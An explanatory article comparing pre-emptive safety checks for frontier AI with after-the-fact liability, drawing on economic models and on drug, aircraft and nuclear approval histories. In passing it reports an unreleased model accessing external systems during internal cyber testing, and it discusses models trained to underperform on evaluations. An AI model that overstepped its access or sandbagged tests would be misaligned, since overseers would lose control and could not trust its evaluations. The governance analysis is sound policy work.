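# Pre-emptive assurance regimes for AI: checking safety before training or deployment

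## What is a pre-emptive assurance regime?

A pre-emptive assurance regime for artificial intelligence (AI) requires developers to produce evidence that a system is safe before they get permission to train, use or release it. Many governments regulate new medicines and aircraft this way. The main alternative is reactive enforcement, in which developers proceed at their own risk and courts or regulators impose liability, fines, recalls or orders after someone has broken a rule or suffered harm.

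Choosing between pre-emptive assurance and reactive enforcement is hard, partly because AI capabilities change faster than researchers can study their effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose rules that are useless or even harmful, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. A pre-emptive regime makes developers wait while the evidence is uncertain, whereas reactive enforcement exposes the public to the risk during that time.

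### Models, training and release

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A training run is the computation that produces the weights. The developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and largest stage of training a general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

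Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies.

Most proposals for pre-emptive checks concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, though definitions vary. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for licensing, applies the term to highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

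Both definitions depend on what a model can do, which nobody can measure before the model exists. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, so a compute threshold is attractive for rules that apply before training. But the threshold is only a rough proxy for capability. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that better data and better algorithms can also produce leading performance, and Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refinement after initial training and from extra computation when the model is used.

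An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might measure how much further a novice gets with a laboratory protocol with the model's help. A safety case uses such results as evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to older safety-critical industries. The context matters because a model that is safe enough for a few vetted laboratories may not be safe enough for everyone.

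Release means making a model available outside the company that built it, either as an online service or as downloadable weights. Internal deployment means the developer's own use of a model that it has not yet released, or may never release. For example, a company deploys a new model internally if it uses the model to write its software months before customers get access to the model.

Rules are often less strict about internal use than external release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies its risk process to models deployed externally but only "in some cases" to those deployed internally. Yet a check at release comes too late for incidents that happen during internal testing. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, August 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal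 cyber testing, and that the company had paused its largest planned run of one type of training while it strengthened safeguards.

### The four parts of a regime

An assurance regime has a rule, evidence that a developer has met it, someone who checks the evidence, and a consequence if the evidence is missing. For example, a government's rule might forbid the release of any model above a certain compute threshold unless the developer can show that the model gives a novice no serious help in making a biological weapon. The evidence might be a set of evaluations and a safety case built on them, the checker might be a public testing institute, and the consequence is that the model stays unreleased.

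Existing and proposed schemes often have only some of these parts. A company that publishes its own test results has supplied evidence without an independent checker. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which outside experts get access to confidential information. This would supply a checker and much better evidence, but they leave the rule and most of the consequence to others, saying that auditing complements regulation and needs standards that companies have strong reasons to meet.

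Pre-emptive and reactive regimes both have rules, evidence and people who examine it, but they differ in what triggers a consequence. A pre-emptive regime stops a developer from training or deploying a model if evidence of safety is missing, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Under reactive enforcement, somebody must first establish that a violation or harm took place.

### Preventing and deterring

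In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) set out what an AI agreement between rival states would need. The first requirement they list is that it be pre-emptive, meaning it would have "to prevent, and not just deter, rule violations". They argue that AI could cause a catastrophe so large that any penalty imposed afterwards would be pointless.

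Deterrence leaves an act possible but attaches a penalty to it, while prevention makes the act impossible. The argument for prevention rests on a premise about the size of the harm, but that premise is not quite enough on its own. A penalty works as a threat before anyone acts, so even if a fine would be useless after a catastrophe, the threat of it might have deterred the act that caused it. The argument therefore also has to show that the threat would fail, which could happen in several ways.

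Penalties may not deter a violator if the harm could far exceed its assets, because it would lose no more in the worst outcomes than in moderately bad ones. They may also fail if the violator expects that it cannot be punished, or does not care. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, give the examples of powerful states that can resist penalties and terrorist organisations that are indifferent to them. Or the developer may sincerely believe that its model is safe. The threat of a penalty gives such a developer a reason to look harder for dangers, but it may still miss one that nobody thought to test for.

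Before anyone gets hurt, a regulator can fine a company for skipping an evaluation, and the penalty remains effective however bad the eventual harm might be. This works as long as the regulator can see the violation and act before the damage is done. The case for prevention therefore also requires that the violation be hard to see, that catastrophe follow it quickly, or that the violator be out of the regulator's reach.

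The argument loses its force where these conditions do not hold. If a model's worst plausible failure is faulty code or bad advice to customers, and investigators can trace the damage to a developer who can pay for it, the prospect of paying should make the developer careful. Prior checks might still be worth having, but the case for them would rest on ordinary costs and benefits, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed long before frontier AI. The premise may also be true of only a few models. Anderljung and colleagues took roughly that view in 2023. They would confine licences to the highest-risk activities, and thought that licensing the models of that year might impose burdens out of proportion to the danger. Models have become far more capable since, so that judgement is a poor guide to current models, though the reasoning behind it still applies.

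In practice, prevention and deterrence overlap. The design that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour relies on chips that block forbidden computations, but a determined state might still break the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion study of how to build such chips, describes the aim as making violations "sufficiently costly and risky to deter most potential violators". A violator would have to work to break the chips and risk discovery before gaining anything, whereas a fine comes later, if at all.

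### Four strengths of pre-emption

Rules that apply before a risky step differ considerably in how much they constrain developers. The table sorts them by what happens if the authority does nothing and by what restrains a developer who decides to ignore the rule.

| Strength | What the developer must do first | If the authority does nothing | What restrains a developer who ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
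| Notification | Tell the authority | The developer proceeds | Fear of penalties |
| Waiting period | Tell the authority, then wait a fixed time | The developer proceeds when the time is up | Fear of penalties |
| Approval | Obtain a decision in its favour | The developer may not proceed | Fear of penalties |
| Technical block | Obtain an authorisation without which the chips will not do the work | The developer cannot proceed | The difficulty of defeating the hardware |

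Only approval and the technical block fit the strict definition of a pre-emptive regime, since notification and waiting periods let the developer proceed once it has filed its papers or the period has ended. As the last column shows, licensing also relies on the threat of punishment, because a developer without a licence is still physically able to train or deploy a model. Anderljung and colleagues nonetheless contrast licensing, as a preventative approach, with enforcement that "penalizes non-compliance after the fact". That contrast holds for honest developers, whose mistakes licensing can prevent, but licensing only deters dishonest developers from deliberate violations.

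A hypothetical developer finishes training a model called Heron on 1 March and wants to release it on 15 March. The developer does not know that Heron can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and government testers would need six weeks, until 12 April, to discover this.

Under a notification rule, the developer files a description on 1 March and releases Heron on schedule. The testers know where to look, but they reach their finding four weeks after the release. The developer can switch Heron off if it runs as an online service, but nobody can recall the copies if the developer has published the weights.

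A 30-day waiting period, which delays Heron's release until 31 March, is still too short. A 60-day period delays it until 30 April and gives the authority 18 days to respond to the finding. But the authority also needs the power to act. If the law provides only for the wait, the authority can warn the developer and the public, but the developer may release Heron anyway.

Under an approval rule, Heron can't be released until the authority approves it, whether the tests take six weeks or six months. Once the testers find the problem, the authority refuses. A harmless model would have waited just as long. If the testers had missed the problem, Heron would have been released as a false pass, an unsafe model that the authority had cleared.

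With a technical block, Heron's chips would need a signed authorisation before they could serve the model to customers, so even a developer willing to break the law would first have to defeat the hardware's controls. The block could also apply during training. Petrie and colleagues describe devices that would run capability tests at intervals and halt the run if the model passed a limit. However secure the devices were, they would catch Heron's model only if an automatic test could find what took human testers six weeks. Petrie and colleagues also call it a very difficult open problem to design evaluations that still work when a developer trains its model to underperform on them.

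Under reactive enforcement alone, the developer releases Heron on 15 March and no one has to examine it. Suppose someone uses it in September and people fall ill as a result. Investigators have to work out that a model was involved and which one, and a court has to decide whether the developer was at fault. If few people are hurt, the developer compensates them and other companies take note, and testing has not delayed any harmless models. But in an epidemic, the case Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse have in mind, the damages exceed the developer's assets.

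### Two audiences

The evidence discussed so far is for a state's own regulator, which represents the public. Rival states may need evidence too, because a state may be willing to restrain its own developers only if it can be sure that others are doing the same. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse use the term "assurance dilemma" for the difficulty of knowing that an adversary will keep to an agreement, even one that benefits both sides. They cite US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about a pause in frontier development and said he did not know whether the United States would agree to one, because China might not pause too.

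Evidence that satisfies the public may not satisfy a rival state, for reasons involving the claim, the checker and the consequences. The claim usually has to be broader, because a domestic regulator mostly wants to know whether the model submitted to it is safe, while a rival also wants to know whether there is another model that nobody has submitted. The rival has little reason to trust a national testing institute as the checker, since the institute answers to the government whose good faith is in doubt. Petrie and colleagues see a neutral third party as the ideal solution, but think it extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers would trust. The consequences are also weaker, because no court can use fines to make a great power comply.

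The most practical difficulty is sharing evidence without revealing secrets. A domestic regulator can demand confidential documents and keep them confidential, but handing the same documents to a foreign rival could give away the technology. Physical inspection helps less than it does with nuclear material because computations leave no physical traces, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that the inspecting side also has secrets to protect. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and a developer who has seen the test can train a model to pass it. He thinks confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that protects data while the chip is working on it, is probably good enough for checks on commercial models, but he would not count on it to withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to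 break it.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit assurance that cover both audiences and differ in how much dishonesty the auditor allows for. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors largely take the company's word. At the second, auditors gather evidence directly over several months but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. The third would catch most concealment, but a very sceptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes were very high. Only the fourth is meant to withstand well-resourced cheating, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that checking US–China cooperation on safety standards may require it. In January 2026 they judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

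Evidence that satisfies a rival may not be enough for the public. A treaty partner might only want proof that a model used less than an agreed amount of computation, but that proof would not help a patient judge whether the model gives sound medical advice.

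## When is it better to check first than to penalise afterwards?

A company can usually make accidents less likely by spending money on precautions. Economists who compare ways of controlling risk look for the one that keeps the combined cost of precautions and accidents as low as possible. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell compared liability, under which a company chooses its own precautions and pays for the harm it causes, with regulation, under which an authority sets the precautions beforehand. He found that the choice depends on four factors:

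- whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm
- whether the company might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

Shavell thought the law was broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. Frontier AI is hard to place in this scheme because the same model can cause both kinds of harm. It could give a shopkeeper bad tax advice, causing an ordinary loss, and also help someone make a pathogen, creating a public health hazard.

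### The four factors applied to AI

A developer has the weights, the training records and the results of its own tests, so it usually knows more than a regulator about how its model behaves. This favours liability, because a regulator that cannot tell risky companies from safe ones has to apply the same standard to all of them. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed that the best uniform standard is the level of care that suits a company of average risk. Under that standard, safer companies spend too much on precautions and riskier ones spend too little.

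But governments know some things that developers don't, such as which weapons a terrorist group is trying to build. Shavell extended his model to cover a danger that only the regulator can see. Under liability, companies that underestimate the danger take too little care, and the regulator can correct this by raising the standard. There are also risks that nobody understands well. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. The less the developer knows about its own model, the weaker this argument for liability becomes.

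The second factor, ability to pay, counts against liability when the possible harm is very large. In Shavell's formal model, a company that causes harm *h* expects to pay

q × min(h, y)

where *y* is the value of its assets, *q* is the chance that it has to pay at all, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Take an illustrative developer worth $20 billion whose model causes $100 billion of harm, with a 50% chance that a court holds it liable. It can lose at most $20 billion, and half the time it loses nothing, so it expects to pay $10 billion, a tenth of the harm.

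This affects how much care the developer takes beforehand. Suppose a safeguard costing $0.3 billion would cut the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. It would reduce expected harm by $0.5 billion but the developer's expected payments by only $0.05 billion, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. A developer with over $100 billion in assets would expect to pay for half the harm, so it would save $0.25 billion, still slightly less than the safeguard costs.

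Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers charged riskier developers more. However, major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the type of harm. Shavell argued that victims might not sue if they cannot trace the harm to its source, or if it is spread over so many people that no one finds a case worthwhile. Both could apply to AI-generated propaganda. Tracing would also be difficult if a criminal used a downloaded model on a private computer, or if several models could have given the same help. But a business whose software fails because of faulty AI-written code probably knows which company supplied the model. A court can make up for a 50% chance of escape by doubling the damages, as long as the developer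 can afford to pay double.

Administrative costs generally favour liability. Under the negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Courts examine a company's behaviour only after harm has occurred, while regulators have to examine it whether or not anything goes wrong. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2013) argues that this makes negligence cheaper to enforce. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives the example of cutting down a tree in one's own yard, where the threat of a lawsuit is a cheaper way to make people careful than requiring permits.

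Checking first is impractical for most uses of AI, since a government could hardly inspect every business that adds a chatbot to its website. Frontier development is different because, as Ball notes, only a small number of firms do it, so a government can oversee them without a huge increase in staff and expertise. The biggest drawback of checking frontier models may be that it delays useful products, a loss that regulators' budgets don't include.

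The four factors support liability for the many small, traceable harms that AI causes, and prior checks for the few models that could do more damage than their developers can pay for. The main complication is that developers know more than regulators, so a regulator may have good reason to check a model but lack the expertise to do it well.

### Using both at once

A government can require a check and also keep the developer liable for harm. Pharmaceutical companies, for example, have to test new medicines before selling them and can still face lawsuits afterwards. In Shavell's formal model, this combination is often better than either alone. Companies that pose a high risk do more than the standard requires, because they would have to pay for the harm. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability, which spares low-risk companies some unnecessary expense.

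In Shavell's model, liability adds nothing to the standard when companies expect to pay for very little of the harm they cause, because none of them then does more than the standard requires. This may be the case for the worst AI accidents. But developers also create many smaller risks that they could pay for, and liability would still give them a reason to reduce those.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in the published version of their paper, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Their model does not depend on companies going bankrupt or escaping lawsuits. Instead, companies are unsure how much care a court will consider reasonable. Let *x* be a company's level of care, *C(x)* the cost of that care, *A(x)* the expected cost of accidents, and *R(x)* the chance that a court would find the care inadequate. The best outcome for society minimises

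C(x) + A(x)

but the company minimises

C(x) + A(x) × R(x)

Because *R* is less than 1, the company expects to bear only part of the accident costs, which encourages it to take too little care. But *R* also falls as the company takes more care, and meeting the court's standard lets it avoid paying anything, which can encourage it to take too much.

The choice depends on how predictable the courts are. If a company knows roughly where the legal standard lies, a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing a case, so it tends to take more care than necessary. If the standard could be almost anywhere, the same extra care barely changes that chance, and the company tends to take too little. The working paper by Kolstad and colleagues gives genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of such uncertainty. Frontier developers are probably in a similar position today, since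 courts have had little chance to decide how much testing is reasonable.

Kolstad and colleagues identified three conditions under which adding a minimum safety standard to negligence liability could help:

- Companies are very uncertain about what courts will require.
- Companies expect courts to require much less care than would be best for society.
- Additional care is expensive at the level that would be best for society.

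Without at least one of these conditions, a minimum standard can make companies too careful. Even where a standard helps, the regulator should generally set it below the ideal level of care, because the risk of losing a lawsuit leads companies to take more care than the standard requires.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found a gap in the 1990 proof. Kolstad and colleagues had calculated the expected payment from the average damage over all cases, when they should have used the average over cases where a court finds the company liable. Ewerhart and Schmitz repaired the proof by assuming that courts award the damage expected before the accident instead of the actual damage, and that uncertainty about the court's view does not affect the probability of an accident. They considered both assumptions mild, but real courts normally look at the actual damage, so the repaired result is an approximation.

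The argument also relies on companies remaining liable after they meet the standard. Ball instead proposes that developers who volunteer for certification by private bodies be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This might attract more developers, but it would remove one of their reasons to do more than the certifier asks. The effect on victims also matters, especially when money cannot fully compensate them. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, a theoretical article about risks that potential victims can partly avoid, concludes that negligence liability alone is inefficient in such cases, which include death and serious injury, and that combining it with regulation may be best.

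### Economic models of AI testing

Economists have started to adapt this theory to AI. In the first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough alone. If testing was cheap, combining mandatory testing with developer liability for harm came close to the best outcome for society, even when developers could not pay for all the damage.

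The May 2026 version, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, focuses on disagreement about risk. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the rest of society about the harm their models might cause, and that a regulator cannot observe what a developer really believes. In their main model, they also assume that a developer can stop further harm by withdrawing a released AI model. The developer keeps the profits, while most of the harm falls on other people.

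Liability fails in this model even if courts work perfectly and every developer can pay. Suppose society puts the chance of a $100 billion accident at 1%, but the developer puts it at 0.1%. Releasing the AI system would bring $0.5 billion in benefits, all of which would go to the developer as profit. Society expects $1 billion of harm, so it would prefer no release. The developer expects to pay only $0.1 billion in damages, so it goes ahead. A developer who saw no risk would ignore the threat of damages.

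A tax charged before release could correct for this only if the regulator knew the developer's beliefs. The tax would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, who would then have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend direct limits on release. The regulator allows release to everyone when uncertainty is low, and a trial with a limited number of users when it is high. It then uses the trial results to approve wider release or order the developer to withdraw the model. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because the same limit applies to optimists and pessimists.

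In the model, this policy achieves the best possible outcome, even when developers have limited assets. But Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by society's beliefs about risk and assume that the regulator shares them. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the policy would keep useful AI models off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, both mostly agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay.

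The trial in this model also differs from a laboratory test because it exposes real users, and people around them, to an AI system that may be dangerous. Guerreiro and colleagues compare it to Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which they describe as a way to learn about risks before wider deployment. Such a trial is a pre-emptive check on general release, but it does not protect against harm that a few users could cause by themselves.

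### When a check is worth its cost

A simple inequality shows when a pre-emptive check does more good than harm, compared with releasing the model unchecked:

p·s·H > D + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the expected harm that the check prevents. *p* is the chance that the model is unsafe, *s* is the share of unsafe models that the check catches, and *H* is the harm avoided by stopping an unsafe model, minus any benefits it would have brought. The right side is the expected loss from checking. *D* is the loss from testing and delay, which every model incurs, *f* is the false-alarm rate among safe models, and *B* is the benefit lost when the authority blocks a safe model.

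Suppose *p* is 1%, *H* is $100 billion, *D* is $0.2 billion, *f* is 5% and *B* is $5 billion. None of these numbers is an estimate for a real model. If the check catches 60% of unsafe models, it prevents 0.01 × 0.60 × 100 = $0.60 billion of expected harm. It costs 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 5, or about $0.45 billion, so it is worth doing. A check that catches 40% costs the same but prevents only $0.40 billion of expected harm, so it is not worth doing. The table shows how other changes affect the result.

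| Case | Harm prevented ($ billion) | Cost ($ billion) | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures, 60% caught | 0.60 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 40% caught | 0.40 | 0.45 | No |
| 60% caught, chance of an unsafe model only 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.45 | No |
| 60% caught, checking and delay cost $0.5 billion | 0.60 | 0.75 | No |
| 5% caught, net harm of $1,000 billion | 0.50 | 0.45 | Yes |

The third row shows how liability can make a check less worthwhile. Liability may already have made developers more careful, which lowers *p*. If it halves the chance that a model is unsafe, a check that was worthwhile no longer is. If developers ignore liability because they are too poor or too optimistic, *p* stays high and the case for checking is stronger. A developer who expects a check may also fix problems before submitting the model, a benefit that the inequality leaves out.

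Even a worthwhile check can block far more safe models than unsafe ones. With the original figures, about 10 of every 1,000 models would be unsafe. The check would catch six of them and miss four, while blocking about 50 safe models. Developers could truthfully complain that roughly nine out of ten refusals were mistaken, although the scheme would still be beneficial overall. Retesting blocked models could reduce the number of mistaken refusals, but would lengthen the delay.

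In the last row of the table, a check can be better than no check and still be too weak to justify release. A 1% chance of $1,000 billion in harm is an expected loss of $10 billion, about twice the expected benefit of releasing the model. A check that catches only 5% of unsafe models reduces the expected loss to $9.5 billion, so the authority should refuse permission whatever the test result. A check that catches 60% would reduce it to $4 billion. The expected benefit from safe models that pass would be about $4.7 billion, leaving a gain of roughly $0.5 billion after the cost of the check, so the authority could permit the release of a model it would otherwise have to prohibit.

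### The case for acting afterwards

Supporters of reactive enforcement argue that people discover many of a model's faults only by using it. Guerreiro and colleagues quote an interview in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accepted that AI poses real risks but said that the only appropriate way to address them was to "ship product and learn". Testers have limited time and mostly look for dangers they already know about. Millions of users will try things that no tester considered, and a long delay before release postpones the lessons from that use.

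This is a strong argument when the developer can repair or withdraw the model. Programmers can fix faulty code, and a court can order compensation for someone who lost money. Early release then brings the benefits and the lessons sooner. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a model by the economist Joshua Gans (2024) in which learning through use can justify faster adoption of AI, provided society can reverse it.

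Rules written early may also cover the wrong systems. Ball points out that many thresholds for frontier models predated "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the initial stage. Those thresholds would have missed reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, argues more broadly that the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order concentrated on measurable risks and neglected AI's effect on public debate, although he accepts that this approach is good at preventing crises in areas such as national security and public health. A court hearing a negligence case does not need to have predicted the technology, because it can ask whether the developer took reasonable care given what people knew at the time.

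A pre-emptive regime can address some of these problems. A limited trial gives developers some experience of real use before general release. Regulators can revise a threshold, or regulate frontier companies instead of individual models, as Ball suggests. But revising a threshold takes time, and a small trial may miss a fault that appears once in a million conversations.

The main objection to acting afterwards is that some harms, such as deaths or the spread of published weights, are irreversible. Learning from use also depends on small failures coming before large ones, because if a model's first serious failure is a catastrophe, the lesson comes too late to prevent it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in which the possibility of disaster gives society a reason to delay adoption while it learns more about the risk.

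However, irreversibility doesn't automatically favour a check. When Guerreiro and colleagues assume that nobody can reverse a release, a trial on the public loses its value, because the regulator can't act on the results. The best policy is then to allow the release if its expected benefits are at least as large as its expected harms, and forbid it otherwise. To do better, the regulator would need a test that finds the danger without exposing the public to it.

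The size of a possible catastrophe does not justify a check by itself either. If the chance of a $100 billion accident is one in a million, even a perfect test prevents only $100,000 of expected harm, far less than the $0.2 billion cost in the example. Supporters of checks therefore need some evidence that the danger is realistic. They also have to count the irreversible harms of waiting, such as the deaths of patients whom a delayed medical model could have helped. If a competitor would soon release an equally dangerous model without a check, blocking the first one might only postpone the harm.

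## What do drug, aircraft and nuclear approvals show?

Governments have decades of experience in approving medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors before use. Their records provide some evidence of how well real checkers find danger and how much their checks cost, which we cannot learn from economic theory.

### Drugs

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test a product, then uses the results to decide what the company may do next. The best-known example is drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company tests a new drug on animals and then on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people who don't have the disease, while Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients. The company submits the results in a large dossier and may not sell the drug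 until the FDA approves it.

The burden of proof is on the company, so the FDA can refuse a drug without showing that it is dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this power also improves the testing. The FDA usually wants more evidence than the company would otherwise gather, so the company runs more trials and follows the FDA's methods more closely. The company also has a reason to keep the FDA's trust, because it will need approval for future drugs. Most of the cost comes from the trials, not from the FDA's decision.

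The American approval system kept thalidomide off general sale in the United States. Companies in Europe sold the drug to pregnant women, and thousands of babies were born with severe deformities. The FDA was still asking the American applicant for more data when doctors abroad linked the drug to the birth defects. The delay protected Americans, but the decisive evidence came from harm to people in other countries.

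The FDA's 1999 approval of the painkiller Vioxx was a false pass. The drug's maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Millions of people had taken it by then.

False alarms and delays are harder to see, because nobody can identify the patients whom an unsold drug would have saved. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the losses from this requirement. He found that the number of new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound not previously sold) fell by about 60%, from an average of 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16 a year between 1963 and 1970.

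Peltzman then used expert ratings of drugs and an estimate of consumer surplus, the amount by which a drug's value to buyers exceeds its price. He found that patients lost far more from missing effective drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones. The net effect was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, summarised his other estimates: development costs had doubled, weaker competition cost consumers an extra $50 million a year, and the sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented had a net cost of $300–400 million a year.

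Studies of this kind had an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policymakers, according to a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive. The essay found no obvious way to settle whether the FDA approved or rejected drugs too readily. It is also hard to tell what caused the decline. The timing suggests the law did, since the average fell from 44 new chemical entities a year in 1959–1962 to 17 in 1963–1966, but thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. Other economists later compared the American industry with the British one to separate the effect of the law from other causes.

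Even if Peltzman was right, his result does not count against safety checks in general. The FDA had reviewed the safety of new drugs since the 1930s, and in the late 1950s its reviews took about seven months on average. Peltzman estimated the cost of the stricter system that followed, especially its requirement that drugs be proven effective. An AI regulator could check only for danger and let customers judge whether a model is useful.

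Regulators can also reduce delay without abandoning approval. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, concludes that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. The vaccines had to go through clinical trials first.

### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate when a manufacturer shows that an aircraft design meets the agency's safety standards. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended certificate, and usually has to reassess only the changed parts and any others they affect. The law lets the FAA delegate testing and inspection to qualified private individuals, including the manufacturer's own employees.

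Flying has become very safe under this system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, credits certification with a major role in that safety. Over five years, the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and the United States had recorded one airline passenger death in more than ten years. Pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation also contributed.

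The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a 1967 design, in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that Boeing added because the new engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS pushed the nose down automatically and could act on a reading from a single sensor. On both flights a faulty reading triggered it repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

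Investigators found that important information had not reached the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes several cases involving Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA:

- In 2013, one of them agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training.
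- Four of them knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.
- In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt "undue pressure".

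Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign in March 2016, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

The inquiries disagreed about how far delegation itself was to blame. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that even extensive delegation could be safe with adequate supervision. It also thought that the FAA had involved too few specialists, and that some of them had limited experience of key technology. The FAA's Boeing oversight office had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. Ending delegation would not have solved the problem by itself, because the FAA would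 have needed even more expert staff to take work back from Boeing.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process did not make Boeing's delegated staff sufficiently independent. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions when the agency was recertifying the aircraft after the crashes.

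The Joint Authorities Technical Review also warned that a complex aircraft can meet every rule and still be unsafe, because no set of rules covers every way its systems might interact. The reviewers thought the process for amended certificates dealt well with individual changes but poorly with their combined effects. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it approved one model and then examined only the changes in each update.

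### Nuclear plants

A company that wants to run a nuclear power plant in the United States traditionally needs a construction permit to build it and a separate license to operate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. To get the construction permit, the company submits a preliminary design, data about the site, and an analysis of possible accidents and the features that would prevent or limit them. NRC staff review the application, a separate committee of experts gives its own advice, and a licensing board holds a public hearing.

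To get an operating licence, the company submits a final safety analysis covering the completed design, operating procedures and emergency plans. This analysis serves much the same purpose as a safety case. The NRC staff and the expert committee then review the plant again.

The two permissions resemble checks before training and before deployment. Before a large training run, a developer could submit its plans for testing the model, protecting the weights and stopping the run if something went wrong. After training, it could submit evidence about the finished model. The comparison is weaker at the first stage, because engineers can predict much more about a reactor from its design than AI developers can about a model from a training plan. A reactor without fuel also can't cause a nuclear accident, whereas a partly trained model may already be dangerous if someone steals it or connects it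 to other systems.

Separate permissions carry a financial risk, because a company can spend years building a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. Since 1989 the NRC has also offered a combined licence, which authorises construction and sets out the tests that the finished plant must pass. The company can't operate the plant until the NRC has verified the results. An AI regulator could similarly specify the evaluations for a finished model before training began, but it would need to be able to add tests if the model developed an unexpected ability.

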